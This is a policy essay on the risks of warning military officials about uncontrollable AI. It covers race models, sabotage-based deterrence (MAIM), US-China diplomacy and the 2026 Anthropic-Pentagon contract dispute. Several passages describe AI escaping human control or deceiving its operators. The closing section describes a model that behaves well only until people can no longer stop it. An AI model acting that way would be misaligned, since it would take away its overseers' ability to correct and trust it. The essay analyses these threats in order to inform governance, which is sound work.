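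Baum replied that officials who worked on AI had already heard of runaway AI, which had been in the headlines for years. Most thought it improbable or too distant to worry about, so he seldom raised it. Instead, he talked about AI that behaves unpredictably and causes unintended harm, a message that applies to today's autonomous weapons and is unlikely to push anyone in the wrong direction. He added that officials vary widely in technical ability, ideology and curiosity, and that advocates should get to know them before deciding what to tell them.

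He liked to start with nuclear specialists, who are used to thinking about rare catastrophes. His example was the Air Force's new stealth bomber. It would be able to fly without a crew, but he understood that the Air Force would keep people aboard on nuclear missions in case something went wrong.

Armed forces have so far looked less competent with AI than Leung thought. Private companies built today's frontier models, and the military has struggled even to use them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with senior security figures, reports that many of them considered adoption the decisive problem. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the military to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. But Leung's first axis also covered the ability to take control of somebody else's AI, and the government has shown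 more of that ability. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off public access to two Anthropic models with a single decision. The NSA's deputy director now wants access to every model.

The evidence on Leung's second axis is mixed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee spoke of a "visceral belief gap", so many leaders may not yet have absorbed either half of the argument. The Pentagon's top AI officer has rejected a unilateral slowdown, much as Leung would have predicted. But Congress has told senior defence officials to study whether people could override advanced AI, which starts to set the kind of precedent she could not find in 2018.

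Baum's first reply is stronger now because even the President has said publicly that AI might be "too super". His gentler message has also gained acceptance. The Pentagon's 2020 principles address unintended consequences, and there is no sign that they set off a race. But they improved procedures for ordinary systems and led to hardly any work on AI that escapes control. Officials can accept a warning about unintended harm without considering the harm that most worries Baum's colleagues.

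### Two warnings that drew attention

Leung fears what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an "attention hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011). Drawing attention to an especially potent idea can increase risk even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a defender who keeps worrying publicly about one of them makes it easier to pick out a potent one.

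In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped draft. They wrote that uranium research might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", and one such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. They noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. They wanted the government to stay in touch with physicists, secure uranium ore and help speed up experiments.

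Roosevelt set up a committee, which first provided about $6,000 for materials. The huge Manhattan Project came more than two years later, after British scientists had calculated that an aircraft could carry a bomb. The letter started official American work on the bomb but was not enough to produce one.

Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition urging President Harry Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. About 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed, but Truman probably never saw it. Katja Grace studied Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret and alert policymakers, and judged his success limited or ambiguous at best (cited in Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

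The letter is an imperfect parallel because Szilard and Einstein wanted a government programme. They feared a German bomb and did not think an American one might itself endanger the United States. An advocate who warns a general about Chinese AI to get his or her attention is making much the same argument as Szilard, and could likewise prompt a government programme.

Al-Qaeda's case is closer to a pure attention hazard. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote in April 1999 that it had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when the enemy drew its attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make. His message was on a computer that al-Qaeda's leaders had used, which an American reporter acquired in Kabul in late 2001. Al-Zawahiri did not say which warnings he meant, but one prominent warning came in November 1997, when Secretary of Defense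 William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how small an amount of anthrax would threaten a city.

Al-Zawahiri's biological weapons project for al-Qaeda began with a few thousand dollars. A Malaysian recruit with a science degree later spent several months trying to grow anthrax near Kandahar, but the group never produced a usable weapon. Warnings about biological weapons were enough to start the programme, but it failed for lack of skill, a problem a major military would not have with AI.

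In both cases the idea was new to the people who acted on it. By 2026 staff officers already know that AI is powerful, so most of the harm from the general attention hazard has already happened. The more specific claim that the first country to reach AGI will permanently dominate the others may still be dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), identifies this expectation as what would drive an all-out race. An advocate can explain loss of control without making that claim.

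### A model of the race

Competitors may cut corners even when they all understand the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how with a simple model. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

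A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, all teams choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this value exceeds 1, every team takes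 full precautions.

With μ = 2 and full enmity, two teams choose *s* = 1 and there is no disaster. Five teams choose *s* = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity falls by half, the five teams choose *s* = 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20 per cent.

Suppose now that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the best two have 1.6 and 1.2. At full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap, 0.4. The runner-up could match the leader only by cutting its own safety to zero, which would guarantee a disaster, so it has no reason to try. The most capable team wins, as it would if every team took full precautions, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. At half enmity, losing matters less to the runner-up, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8.

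The table gives the average chance of disaster at μ = 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing about capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

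A defence ministry could change any of these numbers. Starting its own project alongside two existing ones would add a team, while merging competing projects would remove one. Officials who described a Chinese lead as a national catastrophe would raise enmity. Intelligence agencies would tell each side how far the other had got, which in this example always increases the danger if the teams previously knew only their own progress.

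The percentages mean little in themselves, because they depend on an arbitrary value of μ. All of them fall when capability matters much more than risk-taking. More importantly, the model assumes that every team already understands the danger, and the teams still race, so understanding alone doesn't end a race. A real team that saw no danger might take no precautions, and a warning would improve its behaviour. But the warning would do harm if it also convinced the team that it couldn't tolerate a rival's victory.

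Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that choose how fast to develop AI. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, but would take 69 months under a common rule designed to serve their joint interests. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and about 4 per cent under the rule. The 75 per cent figure is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so only the comparison is informative. Most of the difference comes from the contest to arrive first, although the exact share depends on the assumptions and the method of calculation.

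In Gan's model, when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. This gives some support to officials who reject unilateral restraint, but just as much to a rule that binds everyone. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it does not slow the race in the model.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability research at once, since none could get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's position is dangerous, but the two findings are compatible because Gan's companies share the work itself, which leaves no lead to defend. Military secrecy would hide both the position and the work, so it might make a race less dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model but faster in Gan's.

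There is some evidence that people race when they fear falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a private risk that could reach a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Appetite for risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which also depended on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. The participants were playing a game, but armed forces train officers to worry about falling behind, so the effect could well be stronger among officers.

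### Beall's two races

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, thinks the military can respond with both speed and caution. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) describes two races, one against China for economic and military supremacy and one in which humanity must deal with AGI before it escapes control. Beall argues that America must win the first without causing a disaster in the second, and that confusing the two "invites catastrophe".

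For the first race, Beall proposes tighter export controls and a Department of Defense that is twice as lethal at half the cost. For the second, he proposes alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, classified tests for loss of control, and a treaty with China. He thinks America can survive a race to AGI with China but cannot win one. He also criticises people who avoided talking to Washington for fear of creating an information hazard, because he thinks their silence left many officials unaware that AGI could come soon.

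Beall worked in defence and took the warning about control seriously, which counts against Leung's argument. But he also wants the armed forces to adopt AI much faster. Whether faster adoption is compatible with keeping AI under control depends on the project. Cheap drones do little to bring superintelligence closer, but a larger general-purpose model for planning wars advances both the military race and the race to superintelligence, because both use the same chips, companies and training methods. Officials who accepted Beall's argument would therefore have to judge each project by how much it adds to general capability, which current Pentagon reviews don't assess.

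The first race also has far more support inside the Pentagon. It has contractors, budgets and soon a four-star command, while the second has a steering committee that has yet to report. An official told that America must win the first race and avoid disaster in the second will find the first instruction much easier to follow.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rival armed forces restrain each other. They expect a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none gains by trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI,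 which had defence contracts.

A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as a cyberattack that spoils a training run. If these failed, it might attack data centres physically, and in the worst case threaten other targets. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would build data centres away from cities, agree on ways to communicate and verify, and watch one another closely enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one.

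Monitoring rivals' progress may be the weakest part of deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and in many laboratories at once. A state could miss a breakthrough and lose everything, or mistake a harmless project for a threat and start a war.

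False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that analysts recognise a real attempt nine times in ten but raise a false alarm in one harmless year out of ten. In 1,000 such years there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be wrong. Leaders who believed that hesitation meant permanent defeat might act on every alarm.

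*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to mutual deterrence because it would slow both sides, whereas racing speeds both up. But if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, which would be dangerously unstable. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies another assumption, that outsiders can detect some level of progress and stop it before anyone builds AI smarter than people. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in 2023 for a moratorium that countries would be willing to enforce with airstrikes.

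Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think threats of sabotage are likely anyway, and that governments can only decide whether to make them more stable. This is a fair answer to critics who imagine that rivals would otherwise leave each other alone, but it doesn't make false alarms any rarer.

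Other RAND researchers want to reduce the fear of coming second. Frelinger and Mueller propose that countries become resilient enough to withstand a rival's development of AGI, so that they have less reason to rush or attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. These ideas address the threat from a hostile country with advanced AI better than the threat from an AI that nobody controls, though well-defended networks would help against both.

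A military that adopted MAIM would take the danger seriously, mainly by preparing to stop other countries' AI projects. It would slow its own country's projects only if its leaders believed that a rival could and would attack those projects.

### Bargaining with a known fear

The LessWrong commenter who cited Thomas Schelling described another way a warning could backfire. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argued that the power to hurt is a form of bargaining power, and that to use it, a state needs to know what its opponent treasures and fears. If American commanders show that they fear uncontrolled AI above all else, every rival will learn which threat to make.

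Beall imagines the extreme case, in which states threaten to release unaligned AI as a doomsday device. Such a threat is hard to believe, because the AI would endanger the state that released it. Schelling's work on brinkmanship suggests a more plausible version, in which a state threatens to increase a danger that both sides share without promising to carry out a suicidal act. China, for example, could say that it would build AI faster and test it less unless Washington relaxed its chip controls.

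North Korea bargained in a similar way over plutonium. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its main plutonium facilities in return for a promise of two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. Critics called this blackmail, but the freeze lasted about eight years, and North Korea did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006, after the agreement had collapsed. An adversary who exploits a fear may still show some of the restraint the frightened side wants, which is roughly what the LessWrong author hoped for from China.

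The leverage is smaller if the rival is frightened too. It also doesn't depend on the military alone, since Congress and the President have already discussed the danger in public and the fear can no longer be kept secret. If the military took up the concern too, the fear would be more visible and perhaps more believable.

### How China might read an American programme

Chinese scientists and officials have discussed extreme AI risk in terms similar to those used by their American counterparts. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. Fang Binxing, who helped design China's internet censorship system, warned of autonomous systems that might harm people to protect their own survival.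 A national standards committee told companies to be cautious with any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself.

The same committee gave detailed instructions for blocking content that might undermine the state. AI safety in Chinese policy therefore includes political control, and an official who supports it may have either meaning in mind. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that the concern exists but not how common it is. It covers statements up to mid-2024 and quotes nobody from the Chinese armed forces.

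China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 gives some idea of how its government would judge an American military programme. It calls for risk-based testing and a United Nations institution, and it insists that every country should share the benefits of AI. A secret Pentagon programme accompanied by export controls would conflict with most of this. Hatz describes a study which concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The study's lesson for AI is that a country's rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in that country's lead.

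Alignment research can also look like weapons development, because a system that reliably follows instructions is both safer and a better weapon. Chinese planners have written about "intelligentised" warfare for years, and could reasonably see an American programme to make AI obedient as preparation for using it in war. Americans would probably be just as suspicious if the Chinese military announced a classified programme to keep superintelligence under control. Publishing the safety results would help, because Chinese developers could then use them too.

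Contacts between the U.S. and Chinese governments have increased. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "SI" and the Chinese government calls it "AI". Within a week, President Trump had turned down calls for closer work with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

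In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). These agreements make it less likely that China would treat every American warning as a trick. They don't show how Chinese commanders would react to a large Pentagon programme, and there is very little public evidence on that.

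### Are they racing already?

Supporters of outreach can reply that armed forces are racing anyway, so a warning can only add caution. Much of this is true. The Pentagon calls itself an "AI-first" force and has asked for more than $50 billion for autonomous warfare. By 2016, before most advocates had spoken to anyone there, its research office already wanted general machine intelligence. The law on the steering committee began as a plan for obtaining AGI and gained its safeguards later.

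The Pentagon could race much harder than it does now. Most of its AI money goes on drones and on fielding models that companies have already built, and it does not train frontier models. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Its members accepted that AGI would be powerful and concluded that America should get it first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against such a project because China would see it and respond. If a warning persuaded a few senior officials to support that recommendation, it would do more harm than many cautious testing policies could undo.

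There is at least one partial precedent for restraint, contrary to Leung's claim that there was none. In 1969 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review of American policy on chemical and biological weapons, and that November President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons altogether, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep some options open. The decision was easier because the United States had nuclear weapons and because germs were slow, unpredictable and of doubtful use in battle. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it secretly expanded its own programme.

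AI is much more useful to a commander than biological weapons such as anthrax, so restraint will be harder to achieve. But unpredictability was a drawback of biological weapons, and an AI that might not obey has the same drawback. Officers have professional reasons to reject a weapon that could turn on its own side. A briefing can give them a reason to hesitate by focusing on how hard AI is to control, using evidence from models the military already buys. Opening with the prospect of world domination would encourage them to race instead.

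## Can a badly made case spoil later ones?

An official who sits through a bad briefing on losing control of AI may refuse to hear a better one later. The LessWrong author called this poisoning the well. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave officials new reasons to stop listening. But armed forces have come back to ideas they once dismissed, so the harm from a bad briefing depends largely on how long the rejection lasts.

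### Why officials stop listening

Forecasts that give a date can easily lose an audience. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) describes a former Anthropic employee's widely shared warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030. If people are still alive in 2031, many officials will remember the warning as wrong, even though it only said this could happen. Survival would have been more likely than disaster even if the chance of disaster had been one in five.

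People discount warnings after false alarms. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. People in those places still see a real tornado from time to time, but officials who have tired of warnings about extinction would get no such reminder.

Officials also ask what the speaker has to gain. *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (PBS News, 2026) reported that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay for slowing development of the most advanced models. A sceptic could take the essay as advertising for a powerful product, or as a bid for rules that would burden smaller competitors. Someone who trusted Amodei could take it as honest, because a slowdown might cost his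 shareholders money. Most listeners will probably choose the reading that fits what they already think of the company. Similarly, an official who regards AI safety as the other party's cause can dismiss a briefing without considering its content.

Unfamiliar language can make a case fail even when nobody rejects it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that organisations can recognise the value of outside knowledge only when their own people already know something related. They called this ability absorptive capacity. To a staff officer, an "agent" may be a spy or a nerve gas, "alignment" may mean getting two departments to agree, and "safety" usually means preventing accidents. An officer who hears these words in a briefing on misalignment may pass the matter to the workplace safety office.

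A rejection can also become harder to reverse, because the people who made it then have a position to defend. The historian Elting Morison told the classic story of this. In 1900 William Sims, a junior American naval officer in China, learned a British method of keeping a ship's guns on target while the ship rolled. He sent Washington thirteen reports on it over two years. At first nobody answered. When Sims used harsher language and sent copies to other officers, the Navy's ordnance experts tested the method on dry land, where the gun's inertia could not help the crew as it does at sea, and declared it impossible. After that, some officers called Sims a crackpot. He then wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in 1902 and put him in charge of target practice, and the Navy adopted the method.

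An advocate who warns of extinction has a harder task than Sims, who was an insider and whose claim anyone could check by counting hits. But his story shows that a firm rejection, even one apparently supported by a test, can be reversed within two years if someone senior enough takes an interest.

Other research suggests that early failures may even help. In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon held 247 interviews with officials and advocates in Washington to learn why some ideas reach the government's agenda. He found that advocates usually repeat an idea for years, in speeches, papers and hearings, before a crisis or a change of government gives it a chance. He called this "softening up". On his account, a cool first reception is normal, and an idea that nobody has heard before is at a disadvantage when the chance comes.

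Staff turnover also helps. Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen studied 50 research teams in 1982 and found that performance fell once members had worked together for about five years, largely because they talked less to outsiders. Most American officers change jobs every two or three years, so a colonel who hated a briefing will soon move to another post. Career civil servants, whom the LessWrong author particularly wanted to persuade, stay much longer and may remember a bad briefing.

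### Try now or wait?

An advocate who fears spoiling the case can wait and prepare a better one. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt now succeeds, and *c* the chance that a failure closes the door for good. A later, better attempt comes in time with chance *t* and, if it does, succeeds with chance *q*. The chances of success are then:

- waiting: *tq*
- trying now: *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*tq*

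Trying now can succeed at once, or it can fail without ruling out a later success. Suppose, for illustration, that trying now has a 0.2 chance of success (*p*), that a failure has a 0.5 chance of ruling out a later success (*c*), and that a later attempt, if still possible and in time, has a 0.5 chance of success (*q*). If the later attempt is sure to be in time (*t* = 1), waiting gives a 0.50 chance of success and trying now gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40. If *t* is 0.6, waiting gives 0.30 and trying now gives 0.32. The two are equal when *t* is two-thirds. The last column of the table shows the results if a failure rules out a later success only one time in ten.

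| Chance that the later attempt is in time | Waiting | Trying now, *c* = 0.5 | Trying now, *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

So waiting is better only if there is plenty of time and a failed attempt would often stop the audience from considering later ones. Even with no deadline, trying now is better if a failure rules out later attempts less than a quarter of the time.

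These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out a lot. It assumes that waiting alone improves the case, but advocates may have to meet officials to learn what they object to. Still, if there is no deadline, what advocates learn from a failed first attempt would have to raise the later chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75 to make up for the risk.

The formula also leaves out other advocates. While a careful advocate prepares, a careless one may brief officials first and leave them unwilling to listen again. A 30 per cent chance of this has the same effect as a 30 per cent chance of being too late, and it makes the options almost equal, at 0.35 for waiting and 0.34 for trying now. The formula also treats the Pentagon as a single audience, but it has many headquarters, and news of a failure at one may never reach another. Finally, the formula counts every persuaded official as a success,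 including one who concludes that America must build superintelligence first.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic was on good terms with the Pentagon until late 2025. Intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Much of the public evidence about what went wrong comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms of use for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked the models or enforce the limits technically.

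In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In his January 2026 strategy, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include a similar clause, under a heading containing "Out with Utopian Idealism". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

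Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Amodei said he was describing how the models behave, not second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

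The Pentagon mainly objected that a supplier should not restrict the armed forces beyond what the law requires. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, which no commander would want to do during a battle. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, supports the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

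The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Pentagon's demand reckless for assuming that AI could be trusted to choose targets and kill. Cato also feared that officials would escape responsibility for decisions they left to a machine.

Both positions have some merit. An army can't fight well if a company may object halfway through, but a manufacturer has good reason to refuse to sell its product for a job it knows the product can't do reliably. The usual solution is for the buyer to find another supplier.

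On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Claude's abilities "exquisite" and described Anthropic's concerns as "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "woke" company and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

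The supply-chain label is for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage or spy on sensitive computer systems. As Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, the Pentagon applied it under two separate laws, so the company had to bring two cases, and the courts disagreed.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law dating from 2010 | A supply-chain security law of 2018 |
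| First ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the designation | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish a critic | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

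Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found almost no evidence that Anthropic was a saboteur. Michael had warned in a four-page memo of 2 March that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war, but the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic has no access to a model once the military is running it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Two days after the memo, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

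The Washington judges gave the Pentagon more discretion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident, at a public health agency, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority held that balancing such risks was up to the President and the Secretary. The dissenting judge disagreed over whether the law's definition of a supply-chain risk covered Anthropic. The company's lawyer had argued in May that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude if it didn't meet the Pentagon's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

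The Pentagon held its position while the cases went on. In June it refused Anthropic's request to reconsider (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026). A week after Lin's ruling, Michael wrote that the company was still a designated risk for the Pentagon and its contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 10 September about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models, and that Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

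The request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and there was no public sign of a decision by early December. The Washington designation therefore remains in force.

### Has it changed how officials hear safety arguments?

Nobody has published a survey of defence officials' views before and after the dispute, so the direct evidence is a handful of public remarks. The most telling remark is Michael's response to the former Anthropic researcher's warning about 2030. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, reports that he dismissed it as "fear of data centers, fear of change" and other fears in "one well-written tweet". He suggested that the free market and conversations with industry could deal with any harms.

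Michael's remark shows that a very senior official rejects warnings of extinction, but not that the dispute is the reason. He might have said the same about any warning that gave a date. Hegseth mocked "utopian idealism" in an order seven weeks before the final break, although the negotiations had already begun. In private, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", so he seems to have grasped the argument but objected to letting a supplier act on it.

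The dispute may have done wider damage. Anthropic's two limits concerned civil liberties and reliability, not human extinction. But Hegseth's statement tied them to effective altruism, the movement that has funded much of the research on existential risk. An official who remembers the statement might see any proposal to contain a dangerous model, even one from someone with no connection to Anthropic, as another attempt to gain a veto over the armed forces. This is conjecture, because no official has publicly given this reason for rejecting a proposal.

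Suppliers may also have learned to keep quiet. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If other companies agree, they may stop telling the military what their models cannot safely do. That would be worse than annoyance with one company, because suppliers know the most about their models' faults. No company is publicly known to have held back such a warning, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it.

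Several events after February suggest otherwise. In April senior White House officials held talks with Amodei about Anthropic's new Mythos model, which both sides could use to find weaknesses in software, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, found the administration divided over the company. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. These events mostly show that officials want a good product, and are only weak evidence that the same officials would listen to its maker on safety.

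The President's June memorandum is better evidence. It came more than three months after the break and still required AI to be steerable and controllable, so the government had not dropped the idea of controlling AI after quarrelling with the idea's best-known corporate advocate. The memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling military systems without approval, probably in response to the dispute. Officials seem to have accepted the need for control while making sure they exercise it themselves.

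The subject has also come back after an outright dismissal, though that took longer. JASON called the existential fears uninformed in 2017, and by the end of 2025 Congress had ordered some of the Pentagon's leaders to study whether people could override advanced AI. Better briefings may have helped, but the models had also become far more capable, and the order came from legislators rather than from the office that had asked JASON for advice. Even a nine-year delay may be too long, and an advocate who expects dangerous AI within five years should treat it as permanent in the formula.

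### Messengers, vocabulary and first requests

Military reformers have usually needed allies within the military. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), a study of peacetime change in the American and British armed forces, the political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen found that respected senior officers brought about most of the successful innovations by creating new career paths for younger officers, and that civilian outsiders and military rebels achieved less. Sims is a partial exception, since he succeeded by bypassing his superiors and appealing to the President.

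Support from respected people does not guarantee that a case will succeed. Former heads of the armed services and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington, as did a group of former national security officials, and the company still lost. But such people are hard to dismiss as salesmen or partisans. A company that briefs officials should at least declare its interest and invite them to have someone independent check its claims.

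Baum advises getting to know officials before deciding what to tell them, and opening the discussion with unintended harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Beyond Export Controls* similarly uses vocabulary suited to its audience. The group offers to help national security leaders think through "the key questions they now face", and describes its work in terms of deterrence, escalation, doctrine and workforce skills. It proposes including AI risks in strategic planning and war games, which a planning staff would know how to do.

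The translation into military language leaves out part of the risk, because the group's plan never mentions an AI system that resists its operators. A staff could follow the plan faithfully and study only how AI might speed up a war with China. An advocate who borrows military language should therefore keep one plain sentence about the unfamiliar part, for example that a system may pursue a goal nobody gave it and behave well only until people can no longer stop it. The nearest military idea is probably an insider threat, a trusted person who secretly works for someone else. Officers know that passing a background check does not prove loyalty, so they can see why passing a test might not prove that a model is safe.

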